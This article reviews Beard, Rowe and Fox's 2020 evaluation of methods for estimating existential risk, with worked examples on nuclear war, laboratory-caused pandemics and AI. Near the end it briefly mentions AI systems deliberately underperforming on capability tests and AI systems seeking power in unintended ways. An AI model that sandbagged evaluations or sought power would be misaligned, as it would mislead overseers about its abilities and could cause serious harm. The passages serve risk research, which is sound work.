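# Beard, Rowe and Fox's 2020 evaluation of methods for quantifying existential risk

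## What the paper asked and how it judged the methods

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or bring down civilisation, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the impact of a large asteroid. Researchers want to know how likely these events are, but they cannot work from past cases as an insurer does with house fires, because there are no past human extinctions to count. The astronomer Carl Sagan remarked in 1983 that apocalyptic theories "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". Lesser disasters do leave a record, but whether one would lead to extinction depends on interactions between societies, economies and ecosystems that are hard to model.

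People still publish estimates. Rowe and Beard (2018) collected some of them in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*. The cosmologist Martin Rees gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. Nicholas Stern, reviewing the economics of climate change for the British government, put the chance of human extinction by the end of the century at 10%. He used the figure to help decide how heavily to discount benefits far in the future.

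People use such figures for different purposes. An insurer needs an accurate prediction. A funder choosing between two programmes may only need to know which catastrophe is more likely. Sometimes a group needs a number that everyone can accept, perhaps a lower bound, so that other work can go ahead. Rowe and Beard put Stern's figure in this last category because he chose one that his audience would not think too low. The danger is that someone later takes it out of context and uses it as a prediction.

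In their *Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, first published in *Futures* in 2020, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) asked how people estimate the probability of existential hazards, the specific threats that could cause a collapse or an extinction. They sorted the methods into ten kinds and judged how good each one is.

### Authors and publication

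Beard and Rowe, who wrote the 2018 working paper, both belonged to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, and Rowe also held a post in philosophy at Virginia Tech. James Fox joined them for the journal version. SJ Beard, who then published as Simon Beard, is a philosopher by training and, according to CSER, sits on the editorial board of *Futures*. Beard's doctorate was on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about how many people there should be and what we owe to those not yet born. In the CSER interview *SJ Beard, Academic Programme Manager and Senior Research Associate*, Beard describes wanting to apply that theoretical work to real cases, and so moving to methods for studying catastrophes.

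The philosopher Huw Price, the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn and Rees founded CSER in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. The centre's researchers were therefore assessing an estimate by one of its founders, and they listed Rees's figure among opinions given without clear reasoning.

Rowe and Beard presented early results at a Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk in 2018, with funding from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The finished paper appeared online on 3 December 2019, ahead of the 2020 journal issue. It appeared again in September 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, edited by Beard and Tom Hobson. The chapter is free to read, and anyone may share or adapt it for non-commercial purposes.

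### The evaluation by Tonn and Stiefel

Tonn and Stiefel had attempted a similar evaluation in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (2013). They complained that no existing estimate of extinction risk rested on a suitably rigorous method, then examined seven methods that might do better.

Four of the seven were traditional. In simple elicitation, a person reflects on the matter and names a probability. In the "whole evidence Bayesian" approach, the person splits the risk into mutually exclusive threats and estimates each. Evidential reasoning has the person state how far each piece of evidence moves their belief, with room to leave part of the belief uncommitted. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, each with its own table of probabilities. The other three were newer:

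- building a simple causal model of extinction and scanning the literature for anything that bears on its parts
- asking for a probability only after the person has worked through scenarios in which humanity dies out
- having a computer add up the risk along many different paths to extinction.

Tonn and Stiefel compared these methods on nine criteria. Two were the effort required from the people supplying the probabilities and from whoever sets the method up and keeps it current. Another two were whether the method can model extinction at all and whether it can use scientific estimates of contributory events. The rest were the transparency of inputs and outputs, acceptability to academics, credibility and usefulness to policymakers, difficulty of explaining the method to non-experts, and accuracy in other contexts. Tonn and Stiefel found strengths and weaknesses in every method and gave no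 overall ranking. They recommended using all the methods and showing the results to a panel of experts, who would reflect on them before giving their own overall judgements.

Beard, Rowe and Fox endorsed most of Tonn and Stiefel's recommendations but rejected the panel. They argued that different methods give different perspectives on a risk, and that a panel combining everything into one judgement would obscure those differences, losing insight and introducing bias. It would also make the exercise more expensive, which might discourage researchers from doing empirical work at all. In the working paper, Rowe and Beard had also argued that a count of past events is very useful for a natural hazard whose frequency is easy to establish, but may be worse than useless for a highly uncertain man-made hazard. A panel that considered all the results together might take a figure that is valid in one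 setting and apply it in another where it isn't.

The point about expense is hard to dispute, but the point about flattening is weaker. Beard, Rowe and Fox offered no evidence that panels behave this way. They most wanted the field to adopt structured techniques for eliciting expert judgements, and these also guide a group with varied knowledge towards a combined answer.

### The literature review

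Tonn and Stiefel had considered how people might ideally use the methods, but Beard and colleagues wanted to know how people actually use them, so they needed a collection of published estimates. According to the appendix to the 2018 working paper, the search began with three catalogues: a list of resources on existential risk that the security expert Bruce Schneier compiled in 2015; the bibliography of *Global Challenges*, a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong on twelve risks to civilisation; and an early version of the Doomsday Database, a semi-automated system for finding relevant publications. Rowe and Beard then followed up citations and asked colleagues. This kind of search finds the estimates that existential risk researchers already read and pass on. That suits a paper about what those researchers do, though it could easily miss good work in epidemiology or engineering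 that nobody in the field had noticed.

The review covered only works that gave a number meant as a real estimate. Beard, Rowe and Fox left out a paper on the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations) because its estimate depended on a quantity to which nobody had given a value. They also left out a detailed model of nuclear war that gave no overall probability, and a figure worked out by Tonn and Stiefel that was clearly only an illustration. Works did not have to be formally published. The review includes unpublished interviews with disease experts and a forecast of nuclear war that a team of forecasters made for a private client.

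The working paper's appendix had 32 entries under 11 headings, and by 2020 the collection had roughly doubled. Beard and colleagues report 66 sources in their main text and 67 claims across 13 kinds of hazard in the highlights at the start of the reprint, without explaining the difference. In their notes they number two different works 4, which may account for the difference or may be a misprint.

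Some of the 66 numbered entries share a source. Five come from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's survey of people attending an Oxford conference in 2008. The 2018 appendix relied even more on a single work. Ten of its 32 entries came from Pamlin and Armstrong's report, and four of its 11 headings had entries only from that report.

Of the review's 66 sources, 45%, or about thirty, relied at least partly on somebody's subjective opinion, without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. One survey accounts for five of the sources, so the percentage is a better guide to how many published estimates rely on opinion than to how many researchers work this way. Every source on AI, which many scholars in the field consider the most serious hazard, relied at least partly on opinion, and that finding holds however the sources are counted.

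### Probability of what?

The collected estimates do not all mean the same thing by "probability". On the frequentist view, a probability reflects how often something happens over many cases, so a geologist can derive one for large eruptions from the dates of past eruptions. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief. A person starts with a prior, the probability they assign before taking the evidence at hand into account, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

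P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, for example that a certain catastrophe will happen this century, E is a new piece of evidence, and P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. Suppose one person starts at 1% and another at 20%, and both learn of evidence that is twice as likely if H is true as if it is false. The first moves to about 2% and the second to about 33%. After ten independent findings of that strength, they would be at about 91% and 99.6%, and their starting points would hardly matter. Researchers studying extinction rarely get ten such findings, so Beard and colleagues treat priors as far more important here than in most sciences.

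Beard, Rowe and Fox discuss Bayesian and frequentist notions of probability interchangeably. Most existential risk researchers think in Bayesian terms, but frequentist thinking is more common in public health, and the review had to cover both. This is convenient, but it groups a rate of laboratory infections, which someone could check against next year's records, with a hunch about risk over the century.

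Estimates can also take the form of single figures, ranges, or words with an agreed meaning, such as climate scientists' use of "very unlikely" for 0 to 10%. Rowe and Beard warned in 2018 that policymakers and journalists tend to reduce a range to a single number by taking the middle or one end. Readers may also take a wide range to mean that nobody knows anything about the risk and that dealing with it can wait. In Rowe and Beard's view, an upper bound that stays high as evidence accumulates is a reason to pay more attention.

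Beard and colleagues use "existential risk" broadly, for human extinction, civilisational collapse and any major catastrophe commonly associated with these. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gives the narrower and more usual meaning, a risk that threatens the existence of our entire species. The broad sense let the paper include everything that researchers in the field were citing, including estimates for disasters that would not end the species. For example, the 2018 list has a 1 in 63,000 chance that a particular asteroid would hit the Earth with about sixteen times the energy of the 1883 Krakatoa eruption.

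Beard, Rowe and Fox define the risk from a threat as its probability multiplied by its expected severity, but they chose to examine only methods for estimating the probability. This makes the estimates hard to compare, because many sources did not estimate the chance of extinction. Pamlin and Armstrong put the chance of a nuclear war that could trigger a chain of events leading to collapse at 5% over a hundred years. For a nuclear war that actually ends human life or permanently ruins civilisation, they gave 0.005%, a thousand times less. Their two figures for a global pandemic differ by a factor of fifty thousand. Anyone who takes a number from the review therefore needs to check which event it refers to.

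Beard, Rowe and Fox also make the simplifying assumption of "business as usual", meaning that people go on reducing a risk about as much as they did when it was assessed. In practice, an alarming estimate may prompt precautions that make the event less likely. They suspect that the assumption usually overstates future risk, since it ignores new technology and better governance, but note that economic development can also make global systems more fragile. They do not pursue a further problem, which is that their sources span about three decades, so "as usual" means the efforts of 1990 for one estimate and those of 2018 for another.

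### The four criteria

Beard and colleagues wrote mainly for existential risk researchers, who tend to work in small interdisciplinary groups, and the paper's criteria reflect that. Each criterion has three considerations.

| Criterion | Question | Considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour | Does the method make good use of limited evidence? | Access to a broad range of information and expertise; a suitable way of turning it into a final judgement; ease of adding new information or combining judgements |
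| Uncertainty | Does it cope with how little anyone knows? | Opportunities to quantify confidence or uncertainty; whether it tends to ignore or compound sources of uncertainty; help in spotting and overcoming bias |
| Accessibility | Can individuals and small research groups use it? | Time needed to do it reasonably well; expertise needed to lead the work; other barriers |
| Utility | Do the results help with policy and communication? | Credibility with scientists and non-scientists; useful quantified information; further insight into the risk and how to manage it |

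Tonn and Stiefel's ninth criterion, accuracy in other contexts, has no direct counterpart among these twelve considerations. Beard, Rowe and Fox mention track records when they discuss particular methods, but having predicted well elsewhere does not in itself count in a method's favour. Credibility does count towards utility, although people can find a number credible for bad reasons.

Beard, Rowe and Fox graded every method on each criterion as Very Low, Low, Medium or High. They did not treat the criteria as equally important, and said the weights should depend on what an assessment is for. For instance, a government department with a large budget could give accessibility much less weight than a team of three could.

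Beard, Rowe and Fox call their assessment informal. Some grades in their table straddle two levels, such as "High / Medium", and asterisks appear to mark grades they were less confident in. They mention that "some evaluators" rated one method more favourably than its final grade suggests, so the evaluators did not always agree. The main text does not give the number of evaluators or the rule for combining their views, and the reprint omits Appendix B, which summarised the evaluation. The grades are expert opinions, so a difference of one level between two methods probably should not carry much weight.

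## Estimates from abstract arguments, historical records and models

Half of the ten methods start from something other than a person's overall judgement of the risk. Beard and colleagues graded them as follows, with an asterisk where they were less sure:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
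| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | High / Medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapted large models | High | High | Very Low | High |

### The doomsday argument

Brandon Carter, Richard Gott and John Leslie each developed versions of the best-known analytical argument, which uses no evidence about any particular threat. If you have no reason to think that you live at a special point in human history, there is a 2.5% chance that you live in the last 2.5% of it. If humanity has existed for T years, living in the last 2.5% means that fewer than T × 0.025/0.975 = T/39 years remain. With T at about 200,000 years, that is about 5,100 years, so Gott gave humanity less than a 2.5% chance of ending within that time.

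Other versions count people instead of years, which changes the answer greatly. If roughly 100 billion people have been born so far and 13 billion will be born in the next century, the chance that no more than 13 billion births remain is 13/(100 + 13), or about 12%. Counting years, the chance that no more than a century remains is 100/200,100, or about 0.05%. The results differ because the population has grown so much that the next century accounts for a far larger share of humanity's births than of its years. Fergus Simpson's 2016 version gave a 20% chance that we will not survive the next century. The result also depends on when human history began and on whether the risk is spread evenly over time. Beard and colleagues found that authors seldom show how their answers change with these assumptions.

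Another argument links our prospects to the chance that we live in a computer simulation, and a second links them to the chance that intelligent life exists on other planets. Neither has produced many numerical estimates. Several sources cite a 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani for an estimate based on the second argument, but Pisani never published the paper and Beard and colleagues could not find a copy online.

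Beard, Rowe and Fox saw a use for analytical arguments only as a source of priors, which matter greatly when evidence is sparse. Leslie and Willard Wells both used the doomsday argument this way. But the importance of priors does not show that the doomsday argument supplies good ones. Different versions of it would give priors for the next century as far apart as 0.05% and 20%.

### Extrapolation and toy models

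If a kind of event has happened often enough, researchers can estimate its annual probability by dividing the number of events by the number of years. They have done this for asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. For events larger than any on record, they can assume that sizes follow a regular distribution and extrapolate from it.

The choice of curve can greatly change the estimate. Suppose epidemics killing at least 1 million people occur once every 10 years and those killing at least 10 million once every 100 years. On a power law, epidemics become ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in deaths, so the yearly chance of one that kills at least a billion is about 1 in 10,000. On an exponential curve through the same two points, they become ten times rarer with every extra 9 million deaths, and the yearly chance is about 1 in 10¹¹². Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed a power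 law for deaths from biological attacks, while an actuarial study of influenza pandemics assumed an exponential curve.

For an event with no precedent, a toy model can multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it. Martin Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer, did this for nuclear war in 2008 and explained the calculation to students in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012). He considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba, and used four steps:

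- Something happens that could start such a crisis. Hellman found three cases in fifty years, or 0.06 a year.
- A crisis follows. This happened in one of the three cases, so he used 1/3.
- Someone uses a nuclear weapon. He put this at 0.1 to 0.5.
- Full-scale war follows. He again used 0.1 to 0.5.

The product ranges from 0.02% to 0.5% a year. Hellman called this a lower bound because it leaves out every other route to nuclear war.

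Multiplying 3/50 by 1/3 gives 1/50, and the number of initiating events cancels out, so the calculation's only historical input is one crisis in fifty years. By the standard statistics of rare events, that is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 11% a year. The model also assumes that the risk is constant over time, but Hellman estimated in a later chapter that the worst month of the 1962 crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence.

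For the third step, Hellman had to rely on what people had said. President Kennedy had put the odds of war between one in three and even. His adviser McGeorge Bundy put them at about 1%, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted both advisers' views because they had not known that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and had not accounted for the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons on the island. His reason is fair, but using Bundy's figure would have made the low end of the range ten times lower. According to Rowe and Beard, Hellman also lowered his estimate by omitting some cases to avoid "being alarmist", and deliberately understated the risk so that more people would take the estimate seriously. Using the estimate as a prediction would therefore require correcting for choices that raised it as well as choices that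 lowered it.

### Two estimates of a laboratory-caused pandemic

Some virologists have altered bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which are used as a model for humans. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk that such work causes a pandemic by multiplying the rate of accidental laboratory infections by the chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak. American high-containment laboratories had reported four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year. Simulations and simple models gave a 5% to 60% chance of a global outbreak from each infection. The resulting risk of a pandemic was 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

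Ron Fouchier, who ran such experiments at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, replied with an estimate for his own laboratory in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015). None of the four infections involved a virus, so he put the infection rate below one in 70,000 person-years. He then cut it tenfold for the laboratory's sealed cabinets and training, by 65% for vaccination and by another 80% for antiviral drugs, which left one infection per 10 million person-years. He reduced the chance of onward spread a hundredfold because treated workers would shed less virus, another hundredfold for quarantine, and by half because the viruses were adapted to ferrets.

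| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier (ten workers) |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Chance of spread from one infection | 0.05 to 0.6 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Product per laboratory-year | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Fouchier's upper figure is one event in 33 billion years. His estimate and Lipsitch and Inglesby's differ by a factor of more than 30 million, which matches the "over seven orders of magnitude" that Beard and colleagues reported. Lipsitch and Inglesby also used infections per hour worked at a US government institute to estimate a risk per worker of 0.05% to 0.6% a year. This differs from Fouchier's figure per worker by a factor of about two billion. Fouchier was estimating the chance that an infection passes to anyone else, so his figure for a pandemic would be even lower.

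Beard and colleagues describe this as one model applied to one risk, but it would be fairer to say that the two sides assessed different laboratories. Lipsitch and Inglesby used an average, and Fouchier used a facility with unusual precautions. That difference alone doesn't explain much of the gap, because Fouchier had little data on how well the precautions worked. He acknowledged that there were no exact numbers for the individual biosafety measures, and he assumed the tenfold cut for cabinets and training.

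Lipsitch and Inglesby answered him in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015). They pointed out that even if nobody has seen an event, its true rate could still be as high as three divided by the years of observation. For 2,044 years, that is 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% they had started with. They added that workers in several other countries had caught viruses in high-containment laboratories, and that laboratories commonly underreport infections.

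Other estimates are much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, began with a consultancy's figure of 0.002% to 0.1% a year for accidents in the United States. They doubled it to include deliberate misuse and multiplied by four to cover the rest of the world, which gave 0.016% to 0.8%. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites a count of 14 laboratories doing this kind of flu research in 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate, 14 laboratories would carry a combined risk of 0.14% to 1.4% a year, which overlaps with Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range.

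### Events missing from the record

Historical data can also understate the risk of an event that would have killed everyone. If a thousand inhabited planets each had an even chance of a sterilising disaster every hundred million years, about one would still have inhabitants after a billion years. Those inhabitants would find no such disaster in their past, just as they would if the disaster were almost impossible. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the anthropic shadow. It matters much more for extinction than for ordinary eruptions or epidemics, which leave survivors to record them. Max Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for it in their estimate of the danger from particle physics experiments, but Beard and colleagues found that most work ignores it.

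Rare events can also be missing from the historical record by chance. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, the chance of no hit in 100 years is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%. An estimate based only on counting hits would then be zero. If there had been one hit, the estimate would be 1% a year, 2.5 times the true risk.

The catastrophe modeller Gordon Woo therefore recommends counting near misses as well. A disc with the radius of the Moon's orbit has about 3,600 times the area of the Earth's disc, so, ignoring gravity, an asteroid strike rate of 0.004 a year implies about 15 passes inside the Moon's orbit every year. A century of observation would give well over a thousand near misses, compared with zero or one strikes.

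Rowe and Beard asked whether a plane that misses a building by two metres is a near miss if one that misses by one metre is. Nuclear crises have no comparable physical distance to measure. An analyst who excludes near misses will underestimate the risk, but including them requires deciding how close each crisis came to nuclear war.

Beard and colleagues rated toy models Low on everything except accessibility. Past rates may not hold because conditions change. Laboratories have become safer, for example, while cities have grown and people travel more. Volcanologists often regard one widely cited estimate of supervolcanic eruptions as too pessimistic. For the largest solar storms, the geophysicist Jeffrey Love concluded only that the probability lies "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". The low grade for uncertainty reflects how people have used the method more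 than what it can do, since simple statistics can put a range on most of these figures. Beard and colleagues worried most that people would take the output as objective because the inputs came from history.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A very small estimate has a weakness that better data cannot fully remove. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observed that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

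P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. You think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so your overall estimate should be about a thousand times higher than the report's.

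A one in a thousand chance of serious error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The error may be in the underlying theory, the model built from it or the arithmetic.

An error could also mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but argue that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. A second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses can reduce the problem but never eliminate it.

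The formula makes little difference to Hellman's range but greatly increases Fouchier's. If his argument has a one in a thousand chance of serious error, and the risk in that case is one in 10,000 a year (the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range), the total risk is about one in 10 million a year. That is over three thousand times his upper figure.

### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Safety engineers developed fault trees to study how complicated systems fail. The analyst writes the failure at the top and works back to its causes. An AND gate is used when two causes must both occur, and it multiplies their probabilities, p and q. An OR gate is used when either cause is enough, and it gives 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Both rules assume the causes are independent.

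Suppose a virus escapes from a laboratory only if a worker is exposed, the antiviral drug fails and quarantine fails. If exposure has a 1% chance each year, the drug fails in 20% of exposures and quarantine fails in 10%, the AND gate multiplies these to give an escape probability of 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02% a year.

Now suppose that one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, so that the worker gets neither drug nor quarantine, and that quarantine always works otherwise:

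| | Exposure noticed (90%) | Exposure unnoticed (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug fails | 11% | 100% |
| Quarantine fails | 0% | 100% |

The drug still fails 20% of the time overall and quarantine 10%. But whenever quarantine fails, the drug has failed too, so the yearly risk is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1%, five times the fault tree's estimate. The same objection applies to Fouchier's calculation, which multiplied by separate factors for the drug and quarantine even though both depend on someone noticing the exposure. He argued that electronic monitoring made an unnoticed exposure unlikely, but when the estimated risk is one in billions, even an unlikely common failure could account for most of the actual risk.

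An analyst who thinks of the shared cause can add it to the tree, but a Bayesian network represents shared causes better because every variable has a table like the one above, showing how its probability depends on the variables that point to it. Analysts can also update the network with new information. If the laboratory learns that the drug has failed, the chance that the exposure went unnoticed rises from 10% to 50%, and so does the chance that quarantine will fail. Bayesian networks are rated Low for accessibility because they require so many judgements. A yes-or-no variable that depends on three others needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024.

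Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum applied a fault tree to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In Rowe and Beard's account, the tree identifies six conditions that must all hold before a catastrophe can occur, and leaves their probabilities to other methods. Baum, Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy later used fault trees to examine disagreements between experts about superintelligence. Such disagreements can greatly change the combined estimate. If someone gives each condition a 90% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is 53%; at 50% each, it is under 2%. Including a condition that isn't necessary also wrongly lowers the estimate. The tree is most useful for locating disagreements and finding conditions that someone could prevent, and Beard and colleagues valued fault trees largely for such insights.

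The Low grade fault trees received for uncertainty seems a little harsh. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler used a fault tree to estimate the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and they reported their uncertainty honestly, with a very wide 90% interval of 0.001% to 7%. The grades for Bayesian networks may be generous, because Beard and colleagues found no Bayesian network for existential risk and had to judge the method on work elsewhere, such as a model of catastrophic floods in China. They also noted that the modeller's priors can strongly affect the result when evidence is sparse.

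### A Bayesian network for AI risk

Murray and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, have since built Bayesian networks for the misuse of AI, beginning with cyberattacks. They choose an attacker, a target and a type of attack, then break the yearly harm into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. For example, 100 groups making 10 attempts each, with a 2% success rate and $1 million of damage per success, would cause $20 million of harm a year. If AI raised the attempts per group to 15 and the success rate to 3%, the harm would rise to $45 million.

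The team first estimates what each factor would be without AI, using past incidents where it can. It then picks about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI systems. For each task, experts estimate what the factor would be if that were the hardest task an AI system could reliably do. The experts follow the IDEA protocol, a structured form of group elicitation, and the team has also tried using language models in place of experts.

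In the network, AND and OR gates connect the steps of an attack, and another gate covers cases where choosing one route rules out another. A shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, can have its own node with arrows to several steps. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the harm for each draw.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they assign zero probability to routes to success they have not modelled, and that they leave out the extra attackers that easier attacks would probably attract. They expect to underestimate the risk where rare, enormous losses dominate, and they do not estimate the total risk across all scenarios. They also assume that test results show what an AI system can do. If testers fail to bring out its full ability, or the system deliberately underperforms, every estimate will be too low. They expect this possibility to outweigh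 every other parameter once someone models it. Ord and colleagues make the same point in a different setting.

One scenario takes experts up to a month of part-time work, which is consistent with the Low grade for accessibility. The team believes the approach will extend to biological weapons and loss of control over AI, but has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, with harm measured in dollars. The work therefore demonstrates the technique but does not yet estimate existential risk.

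### Adapting existing models

Some researchers study catastrophes by adapting large models that climate scientists, epidemiologists and astronomers already have. Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan adapted the climate projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to estimate the chance of catastrophic warming. Nita Madhav used a pandemic model to estimate the effects that an outbreak like the 1918 influenza would have today. Such models draw on far more data and expertise than a small group could assemble, so Beard and colleagues graded the method High on rigour, uncertainty and utility. They graded it Very Low on accessibility because only someone who understands models this large in depth can alter them without spoiling them.

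Some ways of using these models take less work. Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman inferred the chance of extreme outcomes from the published uncertainty about warming, which requires choosing a shape for the tail. If doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a two-thirds chance of warming the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, with the remaining third split evenly above and below, a bell curve gives about a 3% chance of more than 6 degrees. A lognormal curve, which has a longer upper tail, gives about 7%. Both fall within what the IPCC calls "very unlikely". Other authors, such as Ian Dunlop and David Spratt, have "corrected" the IPCC's results where they thought the models were mistaken. Beard and colleagues were sceptical of such shortcuts, so the high grades apply only to adaptations done well by people with the right skills.

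Most of these models were not built to study catastrophes, so even a good adaptation uses them outside their normal range. When a model produces an extreme result, specialists disagree about whether it is a warning or a sign that the model has failed. The people best able to judge this usually work outside existential risk research and may know less about how a disaster could turn into a collapse. A climate model can estimate the chance of 6 degrees of warming, but someone still has to judge whether civilisation would survive it.

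## Estimates from expert judgement, including those for AI

Every estimate of AI risk in the review relied at least partly on opinion. Even the fault trees for superintelligence needed people to supply the probabilities. Beard and colleagues graded five ways of obtaining and combining opinions, again with an asterisk where they were less sure:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
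|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual opinion | Low / Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | Low / Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | High / Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

### Individual opinions

Rees gave our present civilisation a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the century. Beard and colleagues describe this as an estimate of human extinction, but a civilisation can collapse without the species dying out.

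Stern's 10% began as an assumption in an economic calculation. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing climate change has to choose how much weight to give benefits a century from now. Stern discounted future people's welfare only for the chance that they would never exist, which he set at 0.1% a year. A benefit in 100 years then counts for 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, of the same benefit today, and the other 10% is the chance of extinction within the century. At 1% a year, the benefit would count for only 37%. According to Rowe and Beard, Stern wanted the highest rate he thought might be justified, and Rees's figure seems to have influenced him strongly, which would mean that the two best-known estimates in the field are not independent.

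In 2016 other people began to repeat the assumption as a finding. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) wrote that Stern's review had "suggested" a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. A full-page quotation in the report called this an estimate and added that, if it was correct, extinction events were more than five times as dangerous to a typical person as car crashes. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), by a risk communication specialist, traced what followed. *The Atlantic* based an article on the comparison, and a critic on Tumblr pointed out that Stern had only assumed the number. Cotton-Barratt's team and the magazine both published corrections, though the magazine's misstated the figure as 0.01 instead of 0.001. Meanwhile, in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, Geier (2016) had told *Fortune*'s readers that the 0.1% was the Stern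 review's belief.

Beard and colleagues arguably made a milder version of this mistake. They left out Tonn and Stiefel's figure because it was only an illustration, but they included Stern's.

Some calculations also depend on a single opinion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic at 0.016% to 0.8% a year, then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe. This gives an existential risk of roughly one in 60 million to one in 1.25 million a year. Rowe and Beard explain that Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted a realistic lower bound to support their case for more biosecurity research.

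With Tonn and Stiefel's more explicit methods, a reader could at least see where a number came from. In evidential reasoning, someone might decide that humanity's record of adapting to environmental change gives 30% support to our surviving the next thousand years and 10% to our dying out, with 60% left uncommitted. They would do the same for other evidence and combine the results with a formula. A critic who disagreed about one piece of evidence could change its percentages and keep the rest. Beard and colleagues found that nobody had applied these methods well to existential risk.

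Few people giving estimates had trained their calibration. A well-calibrated person is right about nine times in ten when they are 90% sure, and most people can learn this in a few hours with free tools. The training uses questions with known answers, so it may help less with extinction, but it would at least discourage false precision. The method gets a Very Low grade for uncertainty because people tend to be overconfident, particularly once their names are attached to a number. Journalists and policymakers like figures from famous people, but scientists generally give such figures little credit, so the grade for utility is Low.

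Individual estimates of the risk from AI vary enormously. Hadshar lists several in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The philosopher Toby Ord gave a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120, which includes outcomes where people survive but permanently lose their prospects. Another author, Fodor, gave a 0.0005% chance of extinction from AI by the same year, which is 20,000 times lower.

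Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, set out his reasoning in steps, each assuming the ones before it:

- By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically (65%).
- People will have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
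- Some systems in use will seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).

The product is about 14%, and Carlsmith's final figure for an existential catastrophe was 5%. A reader who thinks the 40% should be 10% can see that the product would fall to about 3%.

### Surveys, and what they found about AI

Combining opinions can cancel out individual errors. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. A majority of three will be right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But this requires people to make their mistakes independently. If all 101 got their views from the same book, asking them is no better than asking one. People also have to be better than chance at answering the question. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 101 will be wrong about 98% of the time. Researchers have often run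 surveys on existential risk at conferences, where people discuss the questions with each other. It also isn't clear that anyone is better than chance at predicting extinction.

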